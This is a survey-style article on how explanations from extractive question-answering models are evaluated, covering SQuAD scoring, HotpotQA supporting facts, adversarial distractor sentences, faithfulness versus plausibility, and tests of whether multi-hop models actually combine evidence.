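# Evaluating explanations in multi-hop and adversarial extractive question answering

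## Multi-hop and adversarial questions, and the explanations given for their answers

Extractive question answering is a reading-comprehension task in which a model (nowadays a neural network trained on many examples) receives a question and some text, and answers by copying a stretch of that text, called a span. Many systems also return an explanation, which is meant to show which parts of the text, or which reasoning, led to the answer. People use explanations to decide whether to believe an answer and to find out what a model has learned. An explanation that misdescribes the model can mislead them about either. Such errors are hard to catch because researchers can compare an answer with a reference answer but have no reference record of how a neural network got from the text to its output.

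Research on this problem relies heavily on testing with multi-hop questions, which need evidence from several pieces of text, and adversarial examples, which contain text written by hand or generated by a program to mislead the model.

### Copying an answer and scoring it

The usual starting point is SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) had crowdworkers write 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and highlight the answer to each one in the paragraph. For example, a passage on meteorology explains that precipitation falls under gravity, and the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity".

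Two scores compare a model's answer with the reference answers that people gave. Both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is the percentage of questions on which the model's answer is identical to one of the references. Token F1 gives partial credit. It treats each answer as an unordered bag of words and combines precision p, the share of the model's words that also occur in the reference, with recall r, the share of the reference's words that the model produced, as 2pr/(p + r). Where a question has several references the best match counts, and the final score is the average over all questions, usually on a scale of 0 to 100. Take this pair:

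- Reference answer: *movement of the monsoon trough*
- Model's answer: *monsoon trough*

The exact match score is 0. Without "the", the reference has four words and the model's answer has two, both in the reference, so precision is 1, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 2/3. Rajpurkar and colleagues give these two phrases as an example of human answers that differed. People scored 77.0 on exact match but 86.8 on F1, mostly because they disagreed about inessential words like these.

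Neither score depends on how the model found the answer. This is a serious omission when a question is supposed to take several steps. It may seem minor on SQuAD, where one sentence is usually enough to answer the question.

### Questions that need more than one paragraph

*Multi-hop Question Answering*, a survey by Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2024), gives this example of a multi-hop question: How many tournaments has the record holder of the Argentine PGA Championship won worldwide? A reader has to find out who holds the record before looking up that player's wins. Each such step is a hop, and the sequence of intermediate conclusions, ending with the answer, is a reasoning chain.

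HotpotQA is the benchmark most relevant to explanations because it was built by collecting evidence as well as answers. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) gathered 112,779 questions about Wikipedia from crowdworkers. In pilot studies, they found that people struggle to write sensible multi-hop questions about arbitrary paragraphs, so they chose the pairs of paragraphs carefully. For about three quarters of the draws, they took two articles where the opening paragraph of one links to the other, and asked for a question about both. These are called bridge questions. For example, to give the birth date of the singer and songwriter of Radiohead, one must first identify him as Thom Yorke, whose name is the bridge between the two paragraphs.

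The remaining draws produced comparison questions about two entities from the same hand-made list, such as whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant has played for more NBA teams. Some comparison questions take "yes" or "no" as the answer instead of a span copied from the text. Yang and colleagues included these to make readers use both articles. A reader with only the article on Iron Maiden can answer "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?", but needs both articles to say whether the two bands come from the same country.

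In the benchmark's distractor setting, the model receives ten paragraphs in shuffled order. Two are the paragraphs that the crowdworker saw. The other eight are distractors, which a word-matching search retrieved with the question itself as the query, so they tend to share its vocabulary. (A harder setting makes the model search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles.)

The worker who wrote a question also marked the sentences that determine its answer, called supporting facts in the dataset. For example, one question asks for the earlier band of a member of Mother Love Bone who died shortly before its album "Apple" came out. The answer is Malfunkshun, and the worker marked five of the eight sentences in the two paragraphs. A model can train on these marks, and an evaluator can compare them with the sentences the model chooses. However, the marks record what a person needed in order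 to answer, and don't show whether a model needed the same sentences.

Two later benchmarks recur in this literature. In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) combined existing single-hop questions into about 25,000 questions of two to four hops, with filters meant to ensure that each step requires the answer to the previous one. Researchers still test on it, including in *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), which scores answers by exact match. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) introduced 2WikiMultiHopQA, which combines Wikipedia text with the structured database Wikidata and supplies a reasoning path for each question. *ConRAG* (2026) reports that the dataset has 192,606 questions.

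### Paragraphs with a misleading sentence added

HotpotQA's distractors are related text that a search happened to find. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, went further and manufactured a distractor for each question. They took examples from SQuAD, left the question and the original paragraph alone, and appended one sentence to the end of the paragraph. Their main procedure, AddSent, builds that sentence from the question in four steps:

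1. A program changes the question so that it asks about something else. It swaps nouns and adjectives for antonyms, and swaps names and numbers for similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" turns into a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the true one, from a list that covers 26 types. In this case the fake answer is "Central Park".
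3. About 50 hand-written grammar rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each repair the grammar, and three more throw out any version that is still ungrammatical or that conflicts with the correct answer.

AddSent then runs the model on every surviving version and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

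The correct answer stays correct because the evidence for it is still in the paragraph and the added sentence is about something else. For example, a statement about NBC's foreign distribution does not change the facts about ABC's domestic distribution. Jia and Liang checked by hand 100 cases where the added sentence had caused a model to answer incorrectly, and found only one in which a reader could take the sentence as an answer to the question. Human F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5 under AddSent, partly because AddSent uses the worst result from up to five versions, so a careless slip on any one of them counts. With a single approved sentence chosen at random, human F1 was 89.2.

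Across sixteen published systems, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4 under AddSent. One example question is about the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The paragraph names John Elway, and a strong system of the time gave that answer. After the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" was added, the same system answered "Jeff Dean". The new sentence isn't about anyone's age or that game, but it mentions a quarterback, a number close to 38 and a bowl with a Roman numeral, which was enough to change the system's answer. Jia and Liang call this weakness overstability, a model's failure to react to a change of wording that completely changes the meaning.

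Later models did better on adversarial questions but were not immune to them. Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021), in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, trained a question answering system on top of RoBERTa, a language model already trained on a large body of general text. The system scored 92.2 F1 on ordinary SQuAD and 68.0 on the adversarial version. These results are not estimates of how current systems perform. The gap is useful for studying explanations because it provides many cases where a model's good score on the ordinary paragraphs plainly did not come from reading them as a person would.

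### Four forms of explanation, and one question to try them on

Another HotpotQA question is "What is the area of the desert that Ghanzi is in the middle of?" The answer comes from two sentences in different articles. One places Ghanzi, a town in western Botswana, in the middle of the Kalahari Desert, and the other describes the Kalahari as a semi-arid savanna that extends for 900,000 km². The supplied text also gives the area of Ghanzi itself as 117,910 km², which a reader could mistake for the answer.

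In the simplest form of explanation, the model returns its answer together with the sentences it predicts to be supporting facts, here ideally the one about the town and the one about the Kalahari. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020) point out in *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* that this format has the advantage of being readable by people with no background in machine learning.

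Word attributions are finer-grained. An algorithm scores every word of the question and the passage by how much it contributed to the answer, for example by altering the input and observing how the output changes. Software typically displays the scores as a heat map over the text. For the Ghanzi question, "Ghanzi", "desert" and "Kalahari" would ideally score high. Even then, the heat map would not show how the model used those words. The model could have followed the link from the town to the desert, or reacted to "desert" and "area" and ignored the town.

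Pairwise attributions are meant to fill that gap by scoring pairs of words. A high score might link "Ghanzi" in the question to "Ghanzi" in the first article, and another might link "Kalahari" in the first article to "Kalahari" in the second. Ye and colleagues argue that pairwise scores suit reading comprehension better than single-word scores because the task consists largely of relating a question to a text.

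Finally, a model that can generate text can write out its explanation. Here it might write, "Ghanzi lies in the Kalahari Desert, and the Kalahari covers 900,000 km², so the answer is 900,000 km²." This form is the easiest to follow, but the model could give the same fluent explanation no matter how it reached the answer.

So much for what one would hope to see. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, reproduce what a real system returned, in the form of selected sentences:

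| | The system's output | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 900000 km² | Correct |
| First cited sentence | Ghanzi is in the middle of the Kalahari Desert | A supporting fact |
| Second cited sentence | Ghanzi's area is 117,910 km² | Irrelevant |
| Not cited | The Kalahari extends for 900,000 km² | A supporting fact, and the one that contains the answer |

The answer gets full marks on exact match and F1, but the explanation is nearly useless to the person who asked. Someone who trusts the cited sentences will look in them for 900,000 and find a different area instead, so they might well reject a correct answer.

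An output like this is possible because such systems are not required to take the answer from a sentence they cite. In the design that Schuff and colleagues examined in 2020, one component of the network predicts the answer and another predicts which sentences are relevant. The two components are trained together, each on its own human annotations. In the outputs of two HotpotQA systems, Schuff and colleagues found evidence that the model used but did not cite, which they call silent facts, and citations unrelated to the answer, which they call unused facts. The Ghanzi output contains one of each.

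### Right answers by shortcut

The Ghanzi explanation at least looks wrong. If the system had cited the two supporting facts, most readers would have concluded that it found the desert from the town and the area from the desert, and they could still have been mistaken. If the Kalahari was the only desert with a stated area in the ten paragraphs, a model could have answered without using the word "Ghanzi". That would be a shortcut, a way to reach the correct answer without the reasoning the question was meant to require.

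Trivedi and colleagues give a HotpotQA question with this defect. The reader is meant to identify Kurt Vonnegut as the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*, then find the satirical novel he was best known for. But the supplied text describes only one person as best known for a satirical novel, so the first step is unnecessary. Mavi and colleagues' survey lists many studies that attribute a significant part of the accuracy on multi-hop benchmarks to shortcuts and pattern matching. A model that takes the shortcut on the Vonnegut question may still cite both supporting facts, because its training rewarded it for citing the sentences that people had marked. Its answer would be right and its citations would match the human annotation exactly, but the citations would misrepresent how the model reached the answer.

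Attributions can go wrong in the same way. Ye and colleagues describe a yes/no question whose correct answer, "yes", depends on two films both being documentaries. Their RoBERTa model answered "yes", and two word-attribution methods gave high scores to "documentary" in each film's description, where a person would also look. When they replaced the word with "romance" for either film or both, the model still answered "yes". Anyone who saw only the highlighted words would have believed that the model was comparing the films' genres, but its behaviour gave no evidence of this.

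## What an evaluation of explanations should aim to measure

The highlighted word "documentary" would have satisfied a reader who wanted a sensible reason for the answer, and misled a developer who wanted to know what the model was doing. Whether it was a good explanation depends on what one wanted from it. Researchers have pursued at least six goals, often under the single name of "quality":

- Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model reached its answer. It matters most to people who will act on what they learn about the model, for instance by retraining it to remove a shortcut.
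- Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a human reader. People may dismiss an explanation that looks absurd, even if it is accurate.
- Sufficiency means that the cited evidence is enough on its own to yield the answer. A reader can then check two sentences instead of ten paragraphs.
- Necessity means that the model no longer gives the same answer when someone removes the evidence. This guards against padding, since an explanation that cites the whole passage is trivially sufficient.
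- Simulatability is how well a person or a program can predict the model's answers with the help of the explanation. Its appeal is that predictions can turn out wrong, so an evaluator can check them without seeing inside the model.
- Help to a user is an improvement in something the user was trying to do, such as telling right answers from wrong ones.

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness as the main dimensions, and sufficiency and necessity (usually called comprehensiveness in this literature) as narrower diagnostics of faithfulness. They are narrower because removing text tests only one kind of dependence, and it can also produce an input unlike the model's training data or take away context that the model needed.

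A necessity test can also miss evidence that is repeated. If two articles both give the Kalahari's area, a model may rely on one of them and still keep its answer when that one is removed. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of philosophical and psychological research on explanation, describes a graded measure by Chockler and Halpern that accounts for this. It scores a cause as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before removing that cause changes the answer. Here N is 1, because the evaluator has to delete the other copy first, so each sentence scores 1/2 instead of 0.

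### Enough for the model, or enough for the reader

Suppose an explanation for the Ghanzi question cites only the sentence that gives the Kalahari's area as 900,000 km². A model given only the question and this sentence may well answer "900,000 km²", because it is the only area mentioned. The sentence is then sufficient for the model, but a reader who has never heard of Ghanzi cannot derive the answer from it, because it doesn't connect the town to the Kalahari.

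Conversely, both supporting facts together are enough for a reader, but a model trained on ten-paragraph inputs might change its answer when it receives only those two sentences. What is enough can also vary between readers. Someone from Botswana, for example, probably needs only the sentence about the desert.

A claim of sufficiency therefore means little unless it specifies whether the model or a human reader had to reach the answer. In multi-hop questions, if half the evidence is sufficient for the model but not for a reader, the model has probably skipped a hop or already knew the missing fact from its training.

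### Why approval cannot establish faithfulness

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that we cannot evaluate faithfulness by asking people which explanations are faithful. People's approval measures plausibility instead. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can write reference explanations to compare against.

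They also reject human reference labels, because these describe what the model *should* have done, and an explanation method has to explain wrong answers as well as right ones. In the Super Bowl example, when the system answered "Jeff Dean", a faithful explanation would have pointed to the added sentence about the Champ Bowl, which no careful annotator would mark as support for the correct answer.

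An explanation can help people perform better without containing any truth about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with a thought experiment in which a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they trust the right answers more often and do better at their task, even though every highlight misrepresents what the model relied on. Any correlation between how plausible the explanations look and how often the model is right will produce such a benefit.

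I find this argument convincing as far as it goes, but it excludes people's *approval*, and people can do other things.

People can, for instance, predict the model's output from the input and the explanation, then check their predictions against the actual output. Jacovi and Goldberg list this among the existing approaches to evaluating faithfulness.

They also propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning, so it loses information and will misdescribe the model on some inputs. They saw much of the field arguing against methods with a single counterexample, which a critic can always find. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. A method might be faithful enough for judging film reviews but not for question answering.

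They left the scale for others to work out, and researchers still haven't agreed on one. Sun trained models to score better on one test of the faithfulness of their written reasoning, but the gains did not consistently carry over to other tests. For now, a degree of faithfulness can only be stated relative to a particular test.

### The same explanation for a different model

Schuff and colleagues argue that faithfulness and plausibility are independent. If we keep a faithful and plausible explanation word for word but replace the model with one that works differently, the explanation is as plausible as before, because the reader sees the same text, but it is no longer faithful.

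For example, on the Ghanzi question, Model A uses the town to identify the desert and then looks up the desert's area, while Model B looks for any desert with a stated area. Both answer "900,000 km²" and cite the same two supporting facts. The citation describes A's steps correctly but B's incorrectly.

A score computed only from the question, passage, answer and explanation must therefore be the same for both models, so it cannot measure faithfulness. This applies to readers' ratings and to agreement with human-marked sentences, however carefully someone collects them. To measure faithfulness, the evaluator needs further information about the model.

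Independence here means that neither property guarantees the other. Whether the two are correlated in practice is an empirical question. Sun compared three kinds of highlighting and found that pairs of phrases did best on most criteria, but with a trade-off between necessity and agreement with human annotations.

### Predicting what the model would do

One way to tell A from B is to change the passage. If we add a paragraph about another desert with its own area, B may switch its answer, while A should not. For Ye and colleagues, the goal of an explanation is to let us predict how the model would behave on realistic altered inputs, or counterfactuals. The evaluator states a hypothesis, such as that the model compares the two films' genres, and runs the model on altered passages to see whether it holds. The evaluator then checks whether the explanation of the original example alone would have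 been enough to predict the result.

An explanation that predicts "changing this word will change the answer" can be tested, whereas "this word was important" is too vague to be wrong. Such predictions also give some idea of how the model will behave next time, which is what many people want from an explanation.

Ye and colleagues object that deleting chunks of text is unrealistic, because nobody has firm expectations about how a model should answer half a question. In *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out another defect of deletion, which replacing words avoids. Suppose two reviews differ only in the last word, "good" in one and "bad" in the other, and an explanation correctly names that word each time. Without that word the reviews are identical, so the model must give both the same verdict, and one of the two correct explanations fails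 the test.

Someone still has to choose the replacements. Ye and colleagues chose their own for their HotpotQA experiments, and they concede that one, a romance film about smoking, is unlikely. They also use the AddSent sentences, one of which describes an implausible division of Central Park that distributes television. They argue that which alterations are realistic depends on the domain, and that a good explanation method should do well on a range of them. That is reasonable, but the score still depends on which alterations the range includes.

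Ge and colleagues complain that writing alterations by hand keeps such evaluations small, so they search automatically for substitute values that change the model's output. This scales better, but their basic search procedure doesn't check whether the new text makes sense.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoid invention altogether. They turned tables of data, such as patient records, into questions, and used as the counterfactual another real record that differed in at most two features. They warn against three mistakes:

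- Changing one thing at a time misses the ways in which factors interact.
- Random edits produce incoherent cases.
- Large changes test knowledge that the explanation never contained. If a model says that a hummingbird outweighs a pea, its reasoning does not reveal whether it thinks a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill.

Their solution doesn't carry over directly to reading comprehension, because a passage rarely has a real neighbour that differs in only two facts.

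They also measure the *gain* from the explanation, which is the right quantity because an observer can often guess the model's next answer from its last one. If a₀ is the observer's accuracy in predicting the model's answers without the explanation and a₁ is the accuracy with it, their score is (a₁ − a₀)/(1 − a₀), the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. With other language models as the observers, the written explanations of 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored between 11% and 37%.

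Another experiment by Mayne and colleagues complicates the link to faithfulness. They replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The score fell only slightly, from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. They take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But most of the gain remained after the swap, so most of it did not require access to the model's own reasoning. Another model's explanation may be correct, but a good score does not show that an explanation came from the process it describes.

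There is a more basic gap between a model's behaviour and its internal computation. Researchers bridge it with what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, which holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. This is doubtful as a general claim, since two programs can sort every list identically by different methods. Even if it were true, an evaluator observes only a few predictions. Sun reports the related objection that behavioural tests of written explanations measure only self-consistency, meaning whether a model's explanation fits its answer. Tests of a model's internals can address this, but they also require assumptions about which internal signals matter.

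Finally, a behavioural test reveals only how a model responds to the changes someone thought to make. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the paragraphs, the model often changed its answer. They suspect it had learned where answers tend to occur. None of the attribution methods could show this.

Despite these limits, the behavioural goal is probably the most practical of the six for a developer, because an explanation can clearly fail it. But the result should be called predictive accuracy on a stated set of alterations.

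### Who receives the explanation, and why

Following the psychologist Denis Hilton, Miller treats explaining as something one person does for another, so an explanation has to fit what the listener asked and already knows. In one experiment, participants read a police report about someone charged with assault after a school fight, then explained the assault to a partner. They changed their explanation according to what they believed the partner knew. Accuracy alone doesn't determine which cause to mention. Oxygen in the atmosphere was certainly a cause of the Challenger shuttle's explosion and a faulty seal was only a likely one, but people prefer to cite the seal because they take the oxygen for granted.

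People also tend to ask why one thing happened *rather than another*. A reader who expected the answer to the Ghanzi question to be 117,910 km² would benefit most from learning that this is the area of Ghanzi itself. The sentence that states this is not a supporting fact, so a comparison with the human annotations would count it as an error.

Schuff and colleagues conclude that every evaluation applies to a particular group of users with particular goals. A heat map that suits a developer may confuse a member of the public. Evaluators can still measure quality objectively within a group of similar readers, but it matters whether they measure how much an explanation helps or how much readers think it helps. Schuff and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people preferred one of two decision aids but performed better with the other.

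This conflicts with the behavioural goal less than it seems to, because Schuff and colleagues assume that the explanation is faithful and ask what else it needs, while Jacovi and Goldberg accept that usefulness is worth measuring for its own sake. Researchers still disagree about what a simulatability score measures. Mayne and colleagues treat it as a measure of faithfulness. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, run a similar test on yes/no questions and treat it as a measure of usefulness, which an explanation might have without being strictly faithful.

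The results indicate that the measured benefit of an explanation depends on the judge as well as on the explanation and the model. Explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker AI judge by about 30 percentage points and that of a stronger one by about 15. The kinds of altered question that showed the largest gains also differed between the judges.

The goals pull apart most clearly when a model is right by shortcut. With model B, the two supporting facts are enough for a reader to check the answer, but they would mislead a developer. The choice of test should therefore start from the purpose:

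| Purpose | Goal that matters most | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging a model | Faithfulness, approached through simulatability on altered inputs | Predict from the explanation how the model will answer altered passages, then run the model on them |
| Checking one answer | Sufficiency for the reader, and actual help in judging the answer | Compare how often people accept right answers and reject wrong ones, with and without the explanation |
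| Auditing a benchmark | Sufficiency and necessity of the evidence for the model | Supply only part of the evidence, or remove a supporting fact, and see whether models still answer correctly |

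## Checking whether the questions require the evidence they are meant to require

Before scoring explanations, an evaluator should check whether models need the supporting facts to answer the questions. On the Vonnegut question, a model could skip a hop and still cite every sentence the annotators marked. A more accurate explanation, which left out the unused sentence, would score lower. If many questions in a benchmark are like this, agreement with the annotations is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful.

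Whether a question needs several hops depends on both its wording and the supplied text. For example, the first hop of the Ghanzi question matters only if the ten paragraphs give the areas of several deserts. Researchers therefore have to run models on the questions together with their texts.

### Models that cannot combine paragraphs

The early checks on HotpotQA used models designed so that they could not combine evidence. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, ran BERT, a pre-trained language model, on each of the ten paragraphs separately. For each paragraph, the model produced a candidate answer and a score for the possibility that the paragraph held no answer. The final answer was the candidate from the paragraph with the lowest no-answer score. This model reached 67.1 F1 when the best systems on the public leaderboard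 scored just under 70.

One question asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve protects. The reader is supposed to learn from one paragraph that the reserve protects bonobos, and from another that people used to call the bonobo the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so the reader can find the answer without the paragraph about the reserve.

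People can take the same shortcuts. Min and colleagues gave graduate students 200 bridge questions with one of the two needed paragraphs withheld, and they scored 82.1 F1. Another group, who saw all ten paragraphs, scored 87.4. The researchers then sorted 100 bridge questions by hand:

- 27 did require both paragraphs.
- 35 had weak distractors. For example, one question asks what government position an actress held, and the ten paragraphs mention only one actress with such a position.
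- 26 contained more detail than anyone needed. A question about the founder of Kaiser Ventures also describes him as the father of modern American shipbuilding, but the company had only one founder.
- 8 had all the necessary information in one place.
- 4 had wrong or ambiguous reference answers.

Better distractors could fix only the 35 questions. Comparison questions were less of a problem, since the single-paragraph model did little better than chance on those that clearly needed both articles.

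Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested models that scored each sentence without seeing the others. The top-scoring sentence contained the answer for 45% or 57% of HotpotQA questions, depending on the model, compared with 5% for a randomly chosen sentence. These results somewhat overstate how many questions can be answered from a single sentence, because finding the right sentence is easier than extracting the answer from it.

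They also turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test with ten options. A model that saw only the question and the options was right 68% of the time, and one that also read the text was right 70% of the time. The wrong options were random names from the documents, so many were probably easy to rule out. Still, this is a good reason to prefer extractive questions, which don't give the model a short list of candidates.

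All of this proves that a model *could* do well on HotpotQA without combining paragraphs, but not that ordinary systems, which read all ten paragraphs together, did so.

### Adding paragraphs to block the shortcut

Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, tested an ordinary system by adding text that should only matter to a model that skips a hop. They had found such shortcuts in 26 of 50 bridge questions. One question concerns the headquarters of the company where Sachin Warrier worked as a software engineer. One paragraph names the company, Tata Consultancy Services, and another places its headquarters in Mumbai. No distractor mentions a headquarters, so a model can find "Mumbai" by looking for that word. Their program blocks this route in three steps:

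1. It copies the paragraph that contains the answer and replaces the answer with a similar word, here "Delhi".
2. It replaces the title of the copy, "Tata Consultancy Services", with a random title from elsewhere in HotpotQA. If the copy mentions the title of the other supporting paragraph, the program replaces that too. The copy no longer has anything to do with Warrier's employer, so "Mumbai" remains correct.
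3. It swaps the copy in for one of the distractors. It also adds a genuine paragraph that mentions the random title, so that models can't learn to ignore titles that occur only once.

Adding paragraphs to the input lowered a strong system's exact match score from 42.3 to 26.7. In 96% of the new errors, the system's answer overlapped with an added paragraph. The score of a version also trained to predict supporting facts fell less, from 43.1 to 34.0.

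After training on altered examples, the first system recovered to 37.7. This does not necessarily show that it had learned to combine paragraphs, because Min and colleagues saw a similar recovery in a model that reads only one paragraph at a time. They replaced HotpotQA's distractors with the paragraphs that this model rated most likely to contain the answer, and its F1 fell from 67.1 to 46.8. Retraining on similar distractors brought it back to 60.1. The model still could not combine paragraphs, so it must have learned some other way to reject the new ones.

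In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) tested Jiang and Bansal's added paragraphs on later models, Mixtral and two sizes of Llama 2, and no score fell. They argue that the paragraphs are too isolated because they share no named entity with the rest of the text. Their own method therefore adds a complete chain of reasoning to a wrong answer. For example, one question asks how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, a hockey team, played their home games. The program changes "home" to "playoff", and GPT-4 writes two matching paragraphs. In one, the team plays its playoff games at the Maple Leaf Arena, and in the other, that arena holds 4,500 spectators. To reject this answer, a model must distinguish home games from playoff games.

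When these paragraphs replaced two or four ordinary distractors, GPT-3.5 fell from 77.2 to 52.7 F1 and the larger Llama 2 model fell from 67.7 to 53.2. GPT-4 lost 14 points when four were used.

Bhuiya and colleagues point out that a drop in score on tests of this kind exposes a weakness, but a steady score may just mean that the added text was unconvincing. Even a large drop doesn't show which supporting facts the model wasn't using.

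### The test for disconnected reasoning

A more direct approach is to take supporting facts away. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?*, use the term disconnected reasoning for what happens when a model handles parts of the evidence independently and never relates one to another. Their test works on any model. Consider a question about which country became independent when the Cold War started. The supporting facts are that the Cold War started in 1947 and that India became independent in 1947. With invented confidence scores, the test runs as follows:

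1. Split the supporting facts into two groups. Two facts allow only one split, and n facts allow 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1.
2. Run the model twice, each time without one of the groups but with all the distractors. Without the Cold War fact it answers "India" with confidence 0.9, because no other paragraph mentions independence. Without the India fact it answers "Korea" with confidence 0.4.
3. Keep the more confident answer, "India". This way of combining the outputs is deliberately trivial. The model never saw the two facts together, and picking the larger number does not relate them.
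4. Compare the result with the correct answer. They match, so the model can get this question right without connecting the facts. If there are several possible splits, success on any one of them is enough.

To apply this to a whole benchmark, let sᵢ be the model's F1 on question i with the full text, and let pᵢ be the F1 of the combined answer. The average of min(sᵢ, pᵢ) is the part of the score that disconnected reasoning can account for, and the rest is credited to combining facts.

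XLNet, a strong language model at the time, scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA. Subtracting the part of the score attributed to disconnected reasoning left only 17.5 points, about the same as for a much simpler network. Most of XLNet's apparent improvement over that network therefore came from better disconnected reasoning. As a check, Trivedi and colleagues ran a model that reads one paragraph at a time, and as expected, it scored almost the same on the incomplete texts as on the full ones.

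Other systems gave results similar to XLNet's. In *Counterfactual Multihop QA*, Guo, Gong and Lai (2022) ran the test on four systems, two of which used graph networks meant to pass information between paragraphs. All four scored 72 to 76 F1 normally, and 45 to 50 when they never saw both supporting paragraphs together.

Another of Trivedi and colleagues' results is more worrying for explanations. They trained XLNet on the incomplete texts and merged the supporting facts it selected in each run. The merged lists scored 91.2 F1 for choosing the right paragraphs and 75.7 F1 for the right sentences. So a model can cite nearly all the right paragraphs without relating any of them to each other.

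They concede that the test is unfair to a model that already knows a deleted fact. A model that knows when the Cold War started can connect the date to India's independence even if the sentence stating it is missing. This probably mattered little for XLNet but matters a great deal for large language models. Bhuiya and colleagues ran Llama 2 on HotpotQA questions with a needed paragraph missing, and it scored 44.2 F1, compared with 68.7 on a set of intact questions. They attribute this score to shortcuts in the dataset, but the model may have already known the missing facts.

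MuSiQue came from the same research group, and its design follows from a simple calculation. If a model completes each step independently with probability p, it completes k steps with probability pᵏ. If it skips to the last step, it succeeds with probability r, which does not shrink as k grows. With p = 0.9 and four steps, pᵏ is about 0.66, so a shortcut that works 70% of the time succeeds more often than completing every step.

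To keep r low, Trivedi and colleagues masked the first answer where it appeared in the second question, and discarded the pair if a trained model could still answer the second question from the text. They also removed questions that the model could answer without the text. These filters catch only the questions that their models could answer, and those models date from about 2020.

### The Behavioral Necessity Rate

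How much do recent models depend on the annotated evidence? Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, measured this in DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. Their Behavioral Necessity Rate (BNR) starts from the questions that a model answers correctly with the full text. The evaluator deletes one annotated piece of evidence, runs the model again, restores the text and moves on to the next piece. The rate is the average share of deletions that make the answer wrong:

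BNR = (1/|I⁺|) Σᵢ (1/|Hᵢ|) Σₕ (1 − Dᵢₕ)

Here I⁺ is the set of questions answered correctly with the full text, and Hᵢ is the set of pieces of evidence for question i. Dᵢₕ is 1 if the answer is still correct after the deletion of piece h, and 0 otherwise. An invented case with four questions shows how it works:

| Question | Answer with full text | Deletions that made the answer wrong | Contribution |
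|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | 1 of 2 | 0.5 |
| B | Correct | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| C | Correct | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| D | Wrong | Not counted | Excluded |

The BNR is (0.5 + 1 + 0)/3, or 50%. Pooling all eight deletions would give 62.5%, because question B has more pieces of evidence and would count more.

A model might also change its answer merely because someone has cut a hole in the text. Tao and colleagues check for this with a matched control, in which they delete background text of about the same length. On MuSiQue, about 97% of correct answers survived the control and about 75% survived the deletion of evidence. The control does not enter the formula, so a few points of MuSiQue's BNR may reflect general instability. The table gives averages over the three models, in percent:

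| Benchmark | BNR | Accuracy, full text | Accuracy, control deletion | Accuracy, one piece of evidence deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 16.6 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.0 | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 |
| MuSiQue | 27.4 | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 |
| FalseCoTQA | 43.5 | 63.8 | 59.9 | 36.3 |
| Plausible Distractors | 48.9 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 44.8 |

The last two sets are adversarial. FalseCoTQA adds false chains of reasoning to MuSiQue questions, and Plausible Distractors is by Bhuiya and colleagues.

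These numbers are low for benchmarks meant to test multi-hop reasoning. For these three models, five in six deletions made no difference on 2WikiMultiHopQA, although *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, which introduced the dataset, concluded that it "ensures that multi-hop reasoning is required". MuSiQue does slightly better, as expected given its filters.

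Skipped first hops alone cannot explain HotpotQA's low BNR of 16.6%. Each question draws on two articles, so a model that always ignored one and always needed the other would have a BNR of 50%. Even if every failure came from deleting the evidence that contains the answer, about two in three of those deletions would not have caused a failure, so the models must often have got the answer from somewhere else.

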